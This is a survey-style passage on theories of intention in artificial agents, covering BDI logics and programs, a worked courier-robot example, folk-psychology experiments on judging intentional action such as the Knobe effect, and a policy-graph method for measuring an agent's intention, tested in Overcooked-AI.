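An agent can intend only what it believes to be an option. A blindly committed robot that still intends to deliver the parcel when both routes are out of order must therefore also keep believing, wrongly, that it can get through.

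Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. The agent gives up every intention at some point, and it may give this one up only when it believes that it has done what it intended. If its beliefs are always true, it does succeed. The proof has the same structure as the one about Kohl and Everest, and Rao and Georgeff noticed its weakness. It never uses the axiom that connects intentions with actions, so it would also hold for an agent that did nothing on purpose. They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and continues to believe, while performing them, that the outcome is achievable. They say it is reasonable to expect beliefs to persist in this way in a world without surprises, but most robots don't work in such a world.

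They also suggest mixtures. One that interests them is an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. It can change its goal, but it won't reconsider how to achieve a goal once it has chosen a way. Singh was arguing at about the same time that a rational agent ought not to be more committed to its means than to its ends. His view seems the stronger one, because a robot that would give up the delivery fairly readily but would not give up its chosen corridor has its priorities backwards.

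### One delivery, cycle by cycle

Belief-desire-intention programs are simpler than the logics of intention. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described an early one, PRS, which controlled a mobile robot that could start acting with its plans only partly worked out. PRS was first applied to fault detection on the Space Shuttle, and its core cycle has changed little in the many programs descended from it. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues later called the belief-desire-intention model possibly the best known and best studied model of agents that reason about what to do.

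Besides its beliefs, such a program has a queue of events, a plan library and a set of intentions. An event is anything new, such as a request or a sensor reading. The plan library contains plans that the programmer wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger (the kind of event it responds to), a condition that must hold before the program may use it, and a list of steps. An intention is a stack with a goal at the bottom and the plan for achieving it on top. If a step in the plan is itself a goal, it goes on top of the stack with a plan of its own.

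On each cycle, the program looks for recipes that fit the latest events, chooses among them, updates its stacks and carries out one step. It then checks for new events and removes whatever it has finished or can no longer do.

Suppose the courier robot's library has two recipes for delivering a parcel. One requires the corridor to be clear, and its steps are to drive to the corridor entrance, drive along the corridor and hand over the parcel. The other requires a working lift, which the robot takes instead of the corridor.

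| Cycle | New event | Stack afterwards, top first | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to deliver a parcel | Corridor plan; deliver parcel | Drive to the corridor entrance |
| 2 | A pallet is blocking the corridor | Lift plan; deliver parcel | Drive to the lift |
| 3 | None | Lift plan; deliver parcel | Ride the lift |
| 4 | None | Lift plan; deliver parcel | Hand over the parcel |
| 5 | The recipient has the parcel | Empty | None |

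In the first cycle, both recipes fit, and the robot picks the corridor, which has the higher expected utility. In the second, the robot sees the pallet and stops believing that the corridor is clear. The program removes the corridor plan from the stack, keeps the delivery underneath it, and searches the library again for a way to achieve the delivery. Only the lift recipe fits now. If the lift had been out of order too, the search would have found nothing and the program would have removed the delivery as well.

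The robot may well have stored the belief that driving along the corridor scratches the floor, and may have used it to calculate the corridor's expected utility. But scratching the floor is never on the stack, because no recipe has it as a trigger or a step.

Stacks also handle Singh's cafeteria example easily. The program would keep one stack for the tea and one for the coffee, and advance whichever it could. In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024), Yao, Alechina and Logan count this ability to pursue several intentions in parallel as a key advantage of the approach. But intentions can interfere with each other, as when the courier robot needs to be at the lift for one parcel and at the front desk for another. Earlier methods for managing this interference dealt with goals to bring something about and sometimes with goals to keep something true. Yao and colleagues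 extend this work to goals about what happens over a period of time. For example, the courier robot might have to keep its battery above 20% charge until the last parcel is delivered, then return to the charger.

### How often to reconsider

In the example, the robot changed its plan only because a pallet was in the way. It could have compared its options again at every junction, or driven to the end of the corridor without checking. None of the axioms determines which of these three behaviors is sensible.

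Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, thought Cohen and Levesque were wrong to treat commitment as mere persistence. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he doesn't want to go through the training. Joe hasn't reached Mars, getting there isn't impossible, and his original reason for going, a place in the history books, still holds. So he has none of the grounds their account allows for dropping the intention, though dropping it is plainly reasonable.

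One could loosen the rule to let agents drop intentions that have come to require too many resources. Singh objects that the rule then amounts to "intend something for as long as it is useful", which is true but leaves the concept of intention empty, since an agent that works out what is best at every moment has no use for intentions.

Singh proposes that an agent set its level of commitment once, when it adopts an intention, and make it equal to the utility it expects from that intention. The level acts as a budget. A courier robot that expected a utility of 8 from a delivery would keep trying, without reconsidering, until it had used well over 8 worth of time and battery, or had no safe actions left that would use little of either. Then it would either drop the delivery or set a new budget. Commitment varies in degree, but the agent either has the intention or does not. In a later book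 chapter, *Intentions*, Singh removes persistence from the meaning of "intention", much as Rao and Georgeff had done. He doubts that any purely qualitative rule could determine how long an agent should persist, because that depends on the resources the actions use, the benefits they bring, and the computation needed to reconsider.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tried to measure how an agent's commitment to its plans affects its performance. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and has to steer around obstacles. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score as a share of the points available. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before planning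 again. A "bold" agent finished its plan before making another, while a "cautious" one planned again after every step.

All the agents did worse as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared and could take advantage of new ones. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that normally stuck to their plans but reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These did better than agents that followed their plans blindly.

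The last result suggests that a designer can have an agent watch for a few telling events instead of using a timer, as the courier program above does when it reacts to the pallet. Tileworld is very small, though, with one agent and one kind of prize, and its programmer knows beforehand which events are worth watching for. The experiments fit Singh's view that the right amount of commitment depends on the surroundings. They also mean that an agent's stubbornness is poor evidence of how firmly it intends something, since a designer may have set it to suit how busy the agent's building is.

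### The gap between the logics and the programs

No program could meet all the requirements of these logics. In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent believes every logical truth, has it as a goal, and intends it. They acknowledge this as a problem that most possible-worlds theories share. Nothing in a robot's memory corresponds to a set of possible worlds, either. Creel's small prototype, based on the revised Cohen-Levesque theory, had to attach a cost to each fact it inferred to stop the inferences from multiplying without end.

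In many BDI languages, a goal is just an event that triggers a plan, with no description of the state the plan should produce. If a colleague took the parcel off a robot programmed this way and delivered it by hand, the robot would still drive to its destination with an empty tray. It couldn't check whether the goal was already achieved, had become impossible, or conflicted with another goal. An agent must be able to make these checks to count as single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense. AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, can also drop a whole intention when one plan fails, even if another plan is still available. The courier program keeps the delivery on its stack when the corridor plan fails, so it behaves somewhat better than the simplest systems.

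A defender of the logics can reply that the logics were never meant to run as programs. Creel treats Cohen and Levesque's theory as a specification for designers to check programs against, not as a set of formulas for programs to reason with. As a specification, it has done fairly well. Milind Tambe's software for teams of agents and Nick Jennings's work on industrial robots both drew on its extension to joint intentions. But every program violates the specification, because none intends every logical truth, so it can't be applied literally and someone has to decide which violations matter.

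In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed basing an account of intention on what a planner needs to have stored for it, since computer scientists already know what a planner is. He thought that logicians had chosen their problems from philosophers' examples and had ended up with theories too complicated to use. His account keeps a database of planned actions alongside a database of beliefs. An intention is an entry in the database of planned actions, recording that the agent will do action *a* at time *t*.

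Most of the theory then consists of rules for keeping the two databases consistent. The agent can't plan two actions for the same moment, or plan an action if it believes that the action's preconditions will be false. It also believes that its planned actions will have their usual effects, on the optimistic assumption that it will be able to carry them out. If the courier robot plans to drive along the corridor at 3:02, it can predict that the floor will be scratched at 3:02 and use that prediction, for instance to book a floor repair. The robot stores the drive as an intention and the scratch only as a belief.

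Shoham's approach is much easier to build, and it gives a clear account of future-directed intentions. It explains less about the intention with which an agent acts. An entry for 3:02 records that the robot will drive along the corridor, but not that the purpose is to deliver a parcel. The planner computed that purpose, and Shoham leaves the planner outside the theory. Someone investigating the scratch would need the planner's reasoning as well as its schedule.

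### Revising intentions

Shoham's databases need rules for change, as does any theory in which intentions persist. Rao and Georgeff had specified only when an agent may drop an intention, leaving for later how it forms one and how it changes one it wants to keep. Logicians had by then studied in detail how a rational agent should revise its beliefs when it learns something new, but hardly anyone had done the same for intentions.

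Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge took some first steps in 2007, in "Towards a theory of intention revision". They point out that an agent can't revise its intentions in isolation, because they depend on its beliefs about the future and about what it can do. Some of those beliefs in turn depend on its intentions. The courier robot believes that the corridor is clear, and would believe this whatever it was planning. It believes that the parcel will be upstairs by ten past three only because it plans to take it there.

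The robot should treat beliefs that rest on its plans differently from its other beliefs. If the customer cancels, it should stop expecting the parcel to be upstairs but still believe that the corridor is clear, since the cancellation is no evidence about the corridor. If it learns that the corridor is blocked, it has to change its plan, and probably its expected arrival time too. A program that kept all its beliefs in a single list, without noting which ones rested on its plans, could keep expecting the delivery after a cancellation or wrongly drop its belief about the corridor.

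An agent should also revise its intentions as little as possible. A pallet in the corridor is a reason to change the route, but not to drop the delivery or cancel an unrelated collection. The smallest change is harder to define for intentions than for beliefs because plans differ in importance. Keeping nine trivial errands and dropping one urgent delivery would preserve the most intentions but serve the agent badly. These theories do not use probabilities, so a route is either possible or not, and news that the corridor has become slightly less reliable does not force any revision.

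### Joining BDI programs to language models

Programmers have to write a BDI agent's recipes by hand, and people have to address the agent in a format it can parse. Language models can help with both, and several groups have combined them with BDI agents. In 2025, Andrea Gatti, Viviana Mascardi and Angelo Ferrando presented ChatBDI, in which a language model translates between people's ordinary language and the structured messages that BDI agents exchange, while the BDI program still makes the decisions. In the same year, Laurent Frering, Gerald Steinbauer-Wagner and Andreas Holzinger combined BDI agents with language models to make robots that people could instruct more reliably and that could explain their actions.

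With that division of labour, one can still look up what the agent intends. If someone asks the courier robot why it is in the lift, the program can find the lift plan on the stack with the delivery underneath it, and the language model only has to put this into a sentence. The sentence may be wrong, but one can check it against the stack.

A robot's steps are harder to explain if a language model supplies its plans. If a pallet blocks the corridor and the lift is broken, the model might suggest asking a passer-by to move the pallet, a plan no programmer put in the library. The program could add this plan to the stack like any other, track it, drop it if it failed and check it against other commitments. But a programmer chose each step of an ordinary library plan and can say what it is for. With a generated plan, the stack shows which steps the robot has adopted and which goal they are listed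 under, but the model's reason for including a particular step may not be recorded anywhere.

A designer could also drop the BDI program and have the language model write out its "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" as text before it acts. The text under "intentions" records an intention in the sense used by Bratman and the BDI tradition if it shapes the system's later choices as Bratman's plans do, but not if the system would have acted the same way without it.

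## How people ordinarily judge what is intentional

The theories and programs above count a stored plan as an intention if it has a certain function. Most people have no such theory, but they judge every day whether someone acted on purpose. Psychologists and philosophers have studied these judgements mainly by giving people short stories and asking whether a character did something "intentionally". Their experiments are therefore mostly about intentional action and only indirectly about plans for the future.

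### Five components

In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe tested whether people share a concept of intentional action. Participants read short descriptions of behaviour, such as a woman sweating, interrupting her mother or watering her plants, and rated how intentional each behaviour was. Their ratings agreed closely, whether or not the instructions defined "intentionally". Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the study with 46 people and then with 817, and again found close agreement with or without a definition. Participants also gave higher ratings from the point of view of the person acting than from an observer's.

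Malle and Knobe then asked people to write down what it means to do something intentionally. Four things came up reliably: a desire for an outcome, a belief about what the action will lead to, an intention to perform the action, and awareness of the action while performing it. A fifth component, skill, emerged when people judged particular cases. If a novice at darts hits a difficult target by luck, most people won't say he hit it intentionally, even though he wanted to and tried.

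The courier robot's delivery plausibly meets these conditions, if its numbers count as beliefs and desires. The scratch does not, because the robot has no desire to cause it. If people applied the conditions they list, they would never call a side effect intentional.

### The chairman and the environment

People often call side effects intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found this by questioning 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

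The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, but 82 per cent of people said that he intentionally harmed the environment and only 23 per cent that he intentionally helped it. Knobe got a similar split from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said the lieutenant intentionally put them there. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he intentionally took them out. Later studies found the same asymmetry in other languages and in children as young as four, according to *Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011).

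Knobe also asked how much praise or blame each man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional. He suggested that this difference between praise and blame might explain why people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones.

Feltz, in *The Knobe Effect*, divides the many rival explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. On explanations of the second kind, the concept may be as Malle and Knobe first described it, but something interferes when people apply it to the chairman. They may want to blame him, be too angry to judge carefully, or call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing him.

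In *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, Quillien and German (2021) survey explanations that attribute the asymmetry to the concept of intentional action itself. In Knobe's later account, an outcome counts as intentional if the agent's attitude towards it is favourable enough, and moral considerations change how favourable it has to be. Edouard Machery thinks morality isn't essential. He describes a customer who pays an extra dollar for a larger drink. People say the customer paid the dollar intentionally, though spending it wasn't part of his goal. Machery concludes that people count a side effect as intentional when it is a cost the agent accepts for the sake of a benefit. The courier robot's scratch is such a cost, so on this view people might call it intentional even if nobody minded about the floor. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski propose that "intentionally" has two meanings,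 one about the agent's motive and the other about what the agent knew would happen.

People seem to use "intention" differently from "intentionally". Knobe and Burra report in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that people decide whether someone had an intention by considering that person's state of mind, whereas their use of "intentionally" depends partly on whether the behaviour was good or bad. They can therefore say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but had no intention of harming it. His case is a problem for a formal definition of intentional action that excludes all side effects, but not obviously for a definition of the aim with which an agent acts.

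### Luck and skill

Skill, the fifth component in Malle and Knobe's account, is also less simple than it looked. Knobe told people about Jake, who wants to win a rifle contest. When Jake was an expert who made a perfect shot, 79 per cent said that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally. When his hand slipped and the wild shot happened to land there, only 28 per cent did. But when the same sort of wild shot kills Jake's aunt, whose money he hopes to inherit, most people say that he killed her intentionally. Steve Guglielmo and Malle point out that an aunt is easier to hit than a bull's-eye, so the difference may not be purely moral.

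The odds of success affect whether people judge an outcome intentional, even when skill plays no part. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* discusses 2023 experiments by Samantha Ericson and colleagues, in which children try to get a pink gumball from a machine that dispenses gumballs at random. People were more likely to say that a child got one intentionally if most of the gumballs in the machine were pink. They were also more likely to say so if the child had chosen that machine over a worse one than if there was only one machine.

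The agent's own estimate of the chances matters less than the actual chances. In a story by Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman, friends tell a powerful bowler that the pins on one lane are made of metal and weigh 200 pounds each. The pins are actually ordinary wooden ones. He thinks he has almost no chance but badly wants to succeed, and he knocks them all down. People agreed that he did it intentionally, with an average rating of 6.36 out of 7. In another story, a girl expects a tasty gumball and gets one, although the machine is nearly full of nasty ones. Most people denied that she got it intentionally.

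The chance of success can't fully explain these judgments either. Quillien gave people a case from Carlotta Pavese and Paul Henne in which Joan wants to kill Bill. She pulls a lever that shoots an arrow down one of ten paths at random. Bill is at the end of path eight, the arrow goes down that path, and he dies. People gave an average rating of 6.01 out of 7 to the claim that she killed Bill intentionally, but only 2.62 to the claim that she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight, even though both events had the same one in ten chance. In a harmless version, where a contestant has to draw a green ball to win a car, the gap almost disappeared (2.70 for winning the car and 2.20 for getting the ball).

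Pavese and Henne explain Joan's case by what she knows how to do. People think she knows how to kill Bill, but not how to make the arrow take a particular path. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) adds that people also seem less willing to say that someone did a thing intentionally if the person had the right idea about how to do it only by luck.

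### Wanting as a cause

Quillien and German think a fairly simple definition can account for most of these results. An agent did something intentionally to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. This attitude can range from strongly against to strongly in favour, so an outcome can be intentional even if the agent didn't desire it, provided it happened because the agent wasn't opposed enough to it.

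Judgments of intention depend heavily on what people ordinarily mean by "cause". A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people call the lightning the cause. According to the theories that Quillien and German use, people imagine other ways things could have gone, and treat one thing as a strong cause of another if the two are correlated across those alternatives. They also imagine normal alternatives more readily than abnormal ones, and "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

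People think a chairman ought to care about the environment, so they readily imagine one who does. A chairman who cared would have refused the harmful programme, so the harm depended on the real chairman's indifference. The caring chairman would still have started the helpful programme, so the help did not depend on that indifference. When Quillien and German asked about this directly, people agreed much more that the chairman's not caring caused the harm (7.23 on a scale from 1 to 9) than that it caused the help (4.42).

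The same reasoning applies to the courier robot, which values a scratch at −1. It would still take the corridor if it valued a scratch at −2, since 9 − 2 = 7 is more than the lift's 6, but it would take the lift if it valued a scratch below −3. Two people who agree on every fact about the robot could still disagree about whether it scratched the floor intentionally. If one of them thinks a decent robot would value a scratch at −5, they will imagine a robot that spares the floor, and should be inclined to say that this one scratched it intentionally. The other should be less inclined to say so if they think −2 is about right, because they will imagine a robot that scratches the floor anyway.

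The account also covers luck. A clumsy marksman wants to hit the target in nearly all the alternatives people imagine but misses in most of them, so his desire seems a weak cause of a hit. If Joan had not wanted Bill dead, she would not have pulled the lever and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would still have pulled the lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight.

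Quillien and German tested the definition on 19 descriptions of everyday behaviour from Malle and Knobe's list. One group rated how intentional each behaviour was, and another rated how much it depended on whether the woman described wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96. The intentionality ratings were closer to the ends of the scale than the dependence ratings, and Quillien and German suggest that people may be more reluctant to treat intentionality as a matter of degree than to treat causation that way.

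A correlation across such ordinary cases rules out few explanations, since people usually get what they want by trying for it. A more demanding test described a committee of two deciding on an applicant's request for computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. People rated from 1 to 7 how intentionally each man had given the applicant the computers.

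| Rule | Mr A, who usually votes yes | Mr B, who usually votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both must vote yes | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| One yes is enough | 5.39 | 4.83 |

People most easily imagine alternatives in which the men vote as they usually do. If the request needs both votes, it fails in those alternatives, and only Mr B could make it pass by changing his vote, so his vote looks decisive. If it needs only one, it passes because of Mr A, whatever Mr B does. The differences are small but in the direction the theory predicts. If people generally saw more intention in those who break with a norm, they would have seen more in Mr B under both rules.

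The definition also requires the attitude to work in the usual way, by affecting what the agent decides. This is Quillien and German's answer to Davidson's problem about causes that work "in the right way", at least for the ordinary concept. In one of their stories, a brain implant detects that an office worker would like the room to be cooler and turns on the air conditioning without being asked. People were fairly willing to say that the room got cooler because he wanted it to (4.64 out of 7), but less willing to say that he cooled it intentionally (3.15). When he had to make the request in his head, the two ratings were nearly identical.

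The theory has gaps. It gives no clear prediction about the aunt, because the wickedness of the nephew's desire should make it look like a stronger cause, while his luck should make it look like a weaker one. In Quillien's later experiments, judgements about causes predicted judgements of intentionality better than judgements about know-how or chances did, but they accounted for only about half of the effect of luck. In the car contest, people thought winning the car was slightly more intentional than getting the green ball, but saw no difference in how much each depended on what the contestant wanted.

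### Robots and language models

People readily attribute intentions to things. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a classic animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel whose viewers saw moving triangles and circles as chasing, fighting and escaping from one another. Users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding based on quite superficial cues. People would probably talk about a robot's intentions too, but it is harder to tell whether they would mean the same thing as when they talk about a person's.

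People who say that a robot intends something might mean only that it is useful to treat the robot as if it had beliefs and goals, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. Their willingness to say such things also depends on their other beliefs. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Spatola and colleagues showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, those more inclined to see life or spirit in things were readier to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, those with this inclination were readier to attribute emotion, but not thought. People may therefore attribute one part of a human mind to a robot and not another. This is consistent with people having a weaker concept of intention for machines, but doesn't show that they do.

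Even if people apply the same concept to robots and humans, they might judge the same act differently. If Quillien and German are right, a side effect seems intentional when people think the agent ought to have minded it more. If people don't expect a robot to care about the environment as they expect a chairman to, they should be less likely to say that it harmed the environment intentionally. They might also expect the robot's owner to care instead.

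Language models produce text that people normally take as evidence of intentions. Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and think it may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. They don't conclude that every such attribution is wrong. But if a model writes that it deleted a file on purpose, a reader who concludes that the deletion was intentional may be relying only on that sentence, not on anything that led to the deletion.

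### Using the evidence to judge a definition

Some researchers want experiments like these to shape official definitions. Malle and Nelson (2003) contrast ordinary people's consistent use of the concept with the "bewildering variety" of legal terms for states of mind, and hope to bring the law closer to ordinary usage. One practical reason to do so is that jurors apply the ordinary concept, as will most people who read a report saying that a robot did or did not intend some damage. If the report uses "intend" in another sense, they will misunderstand it.

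Knobe was more cautious. He wrote that ordinary language is not a "court of final appeal" and that we might decide side effects are unintentional whatever people usually say. Malle and Knobe (2001) likewise set aside the question of what intentions really are and studied only how people use the concept to interpret behaviour. A survey can show that a definition departs from common usage, but not which of the two we should follow. That is especially uncertain if the usage comes partly from a wish to blame somebody.

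An engineer also could not simply program the ordinary concept into a machine that judges other machines. Quillien and German say their definition is short only because it relies on people's existing abilities to reason about minds and pick out causes. A program that applied the definition to the courier robot would need a standard for how much a robot ought to mind scratching a floor.

Readers of the stories also know what the characters want or care about, which is usually unknown in practice. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, and readers know that Joan wants Bill dead. An investigator who finds a scratched floor has to work out what the robot was trying to do before applying the experiments' findings, and the experiments provide no method for doing so.

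## Intention as the probability of reaching a hypothesised goal

An investigator who cannot inspect a robot's program can still watch the robot, guess its goal, and check how often it reaches that goal. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) formalises this procedure by measuring an agent's intention to do something as the probability that the agent will do it from its current situation.

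The method is meant to explain an agent's behaviour to people. HPAI, the research group behind it, gives the example of someone who asks a chef why he is filling a pot with water and is told that the pot was empty and the hob was free. Both facts may have affected what the chef did, but the person was asking about his goal, which was to cook pasta. Many tools for explaining artificial agents give answers like the chef's because they look for features of the current situation that led to the action.

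### Recording an agent as a graph

The observer records the agent many times and describes each moment with a few predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the robot has a parcel". Moments with the same description count as the same state. The observer then counts how often each state occurs, how often the agent takes each action in it, and how often each state follows that action. These counts give estimates of P(*s*), P(*a* | *s*) and P(*s′* | *a*, *s*), which form a policy graph with a node for each state and arrows for the transitions between states.

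In 2017, Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah used similar graphs to let robots explain their behaviour. The explanations covered only the immediate action, for example that a robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part.

A graph's usefulness depends on how its states are described. Descriptions that are too coarse lump together situations that the agent treats differently, while descriptions that are too fine create so many states that the observer sees each one only a few times. Some related methods covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) use an algorithm to group the states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues prefer predicates written by people, because an algorithm may draw an arbitrary line between, say, "high sugar" and "low sugar" that means nothing to the person who wants the explanation.

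One way to check a graph is to build a copy of the agent that picks its actions with the graph's probabilities. *Policy graphs in action*, a demonstration in two environments, found that such copies can behave much like the originals. But in one test by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the copy's score differed from the original's by 108 points, the original's entire average score. The graph's description had left out where the agent's partner was standing. When they added this, the difference fell to less than one point.

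Suppose an observer watches the courier robot make 100 trips down the corridor, noting its state at regular intervals. With invented counts that fit the robot's 0.9 chance of delivery, the record might look like this:

| State | Times observed | What the robot does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, with a parcel | 100 | Enters the corridor | Corridor (100) |
| Corridor, with a parcel | 125 | Drives on | Door (90), still in the corridor (25), stuck (10) |
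| Recipient's door, with a parcel | 90 | Hands over the parcel | Trip ends |
| Stuck | 10 | Stops | Trip ends |

### Working backwards from a goal

The observer now hypothesises something the robot might want, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call a desire. Nothing inside the robot has to correspond to it. Formally, a desire *d* consists of a set of states S_d and an action *a*_d that fulfils the desire in those states. For delivery, S_d contains only the state of being at the recipient's door with the parcel, and *a*_d is handing it over.

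The intention value is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from state *s*:

I_d(*s*) = Σ P(path) · P(*a*_d | last state of the path), summed over all paths from *s* to a state in S_d.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its actions and transitions. The shortest path from the depot to the door has a probability of 90/125 = 0.72. The robot may also spend any number of extra intervals in the corridor, each of which multiplies the path's probability by 0.2, so the probability is 0.144 with one extra interval, 0.0288 with two, and so on. The probabilities of all these paths sum to 0.72 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.9.

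Since there can be infinitely many paths, the algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. It gives every state a value of 0, then adds P(*a*_d | *s*) to each state in S_d. The robot always hands over the parcel at the door, so the door gets 1.
2. It passes this amount back to every state that can lead to the door, multiplied by the probability of the transition. The corridor gets 0.72.
3. It passes the 0.72 back in the same way. The depot gets all of it, and the corridor gets another 0.144, because the robot is sometimes still in the corridor at the next observation.
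4. It repeats this with each new amount until the amounts fall below a cutoff, usually 0.0001.

Here the corridor receives six amounts before the algorithm stops. The corridor and the depot end up just below 0.9, the door has 1, and the stuck state has 0.

If the recording continued after the handover, the robot might deliver another parcel. The algorithm therefore passes nothing back through a handover. Otherwise it would calculate the expected number of deliveries, which can be more than 1.

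The full sum is the same kind of reaching probability that a model checker calculates for a Markov decision process, except that the observer has estimated the model from counts. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues connect it to Cohen and Levesque's theory by saying that an agent intends something if it can achieve it and is committed to doing so. They take the recorded transitions to show what is possible and the recorded actions to show the commitment. This commitment is much thinner than Cohen and Levesque's because it has no rule for when the agent may give up.

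### The commitment threshold

An intention value of 0.03 would be weak grounds for saying that the robot intends to deliver the parcel, so the observer chooses a commitment threshold, C, and attributes an intention only in states where the value is at least C. Despite its name, the threshold reflects the observer's scepticism and does not depend on the robot's commitment.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two metrics to evaluate a given threshold. The *attributed intention probability* is the share of observed moments at which the observer attributes the intention, and it measures how much of the behaviour the observer can explain. The *expected intention* is the average intention value over those moments. It is therefore the probability that an attributed intention will be fulfilled, and it measures how reliable the explanations are.

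With a threshold of 0.5, the observer attributes an intention to deliver in every state except the stuck state. This covers 315 of the 325 observations, or 97%, and the expected intention is (225 × 0.9 + 90 × 1) / 315 = 0.93. With a threshold of 0.95, the observer attributes the intention only at the door. The expected intention rises to 1, but the observer can explain only 28% of the observations, all of them just before the handover.

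Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in their experiments. HPAI calls this a reasonable compromise because expected intention stayed above 80% in all cases and much of the behaviour still had an explanation.

### Asking what, how and why

Once the graph has intention values, the observer can use it to answer questions addressed to the agent, such as "What do you intend to do?" The answer is every desire whose intention value in the current state reaches the threshold. For the courier robot at the depot, that is delivering the parcel, with a value of 0.9.

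To answer the question "How do you plan to do it?", one algorithm traces a route through the graph by always moving to the next state with the highest intention value. The resulting answer is that the robot will enter the corridor, drive on and hand over the parcel. This answer is optimistic, so a second algorithm draws random continuations from the graph, including those that fail.

"Why are you doing this?" requires a comparison. For action *a* in state *s*, the algorithm calculates how much the action raises the intention value on average:

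Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) · I_d(*s′*) − I_d(*s*), summed over the next states *s′*.

An action furthers the desire if the result is positive. Otherwise, the action may still be a gamble with some chance of raising the value. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare this to playing the lottery, which people do to win money even though they will probably lose. An action that passes neither test counts as unintentional, at least for the desires on the observer's list.

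The courier robot always drives on when it is in the corridor, so the average increase is zero: 0.72 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0 − 0.9 = 0. The intention value already accounts for the robot driving on, so doing so cannot raise it on average. The observer can say only that driving on has a 0.72 chance of raising the value from 0.9 to 1. The average increase is also zero for any other agent that always takes the same action in a given state. A positive average means that an action serves the desire better than the other actions the agent sometimes takes there, so the test works best on agents that are somewhat inconsistent.

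### Soup in two kitchens

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a simple cooking game for two agents. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and take it to a service area, and they score only when one of them serves soup. In the Simple layout, the kitchen is so cramped that they often collide. In Random 0, a counter separates them, and the left agent has to pass onions and dishes across because it can't reach the pots or the service area.

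There were three pairs of agents, and the learning agents were trained from scratch for each layout. Training stopped before they had found the best policy, so they sometimes behaved erratically. The table gives each pair's average score over 500 episodes.

| Pair | Simple | Random 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained together | 387.9 | 395.0 |
| An imitation of human players, and an agent trained to work with it | 251.3 | 108.0 |
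| An agent that moves at random, and one of the trained agents | 21.6 | 7.6 |

To build the graphs, the researchers observed 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. They hypothesised that agents wanted to start cooking by putting an onion in an empty pot, to add onions to a pot that already had some, and to serve soup. They set the commitment threshold at 0.5.

In Simple, the metrics showed a division of labour in both competent pairs, with one agent cooking and the other serving. The two agents trained together never did each other's jobs. In Random 0, the agents on the left had no intentions because they couldn't fulfil any of the listed desires, which did not include passing things over the counter.

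In one state from Simple, the agent trained to work with the human imitation is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention value for serving is only 0.505, so an observer with a threshold of 0.51 would say that it had no intention of serving. Interacting with the pot raises the value by 0.08 on average, and the suggested plan is to pick up the soup, move right, move down and serve. The researchers found that the value was so low because the partner was close to the dishes and might be about to take one, in which case the agent often left the serving to its partner.

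The 0.505 seems too low to be the probability that the agent will ever serve soup again. This agent does most of its pair's serving, and it would probably serve later in the episode even if it gave up this time. The algorithm's cutoff probably explains the gap, because it drops long paths that are individually unlikely but may have a substantial combined probability. In practice, the value seems to measure how likely the agent is to reach the goal fairly soon. That may be closer to what people mean by an intention, but it also makes the value depend on a setting that was introduced to make the calculation finish.

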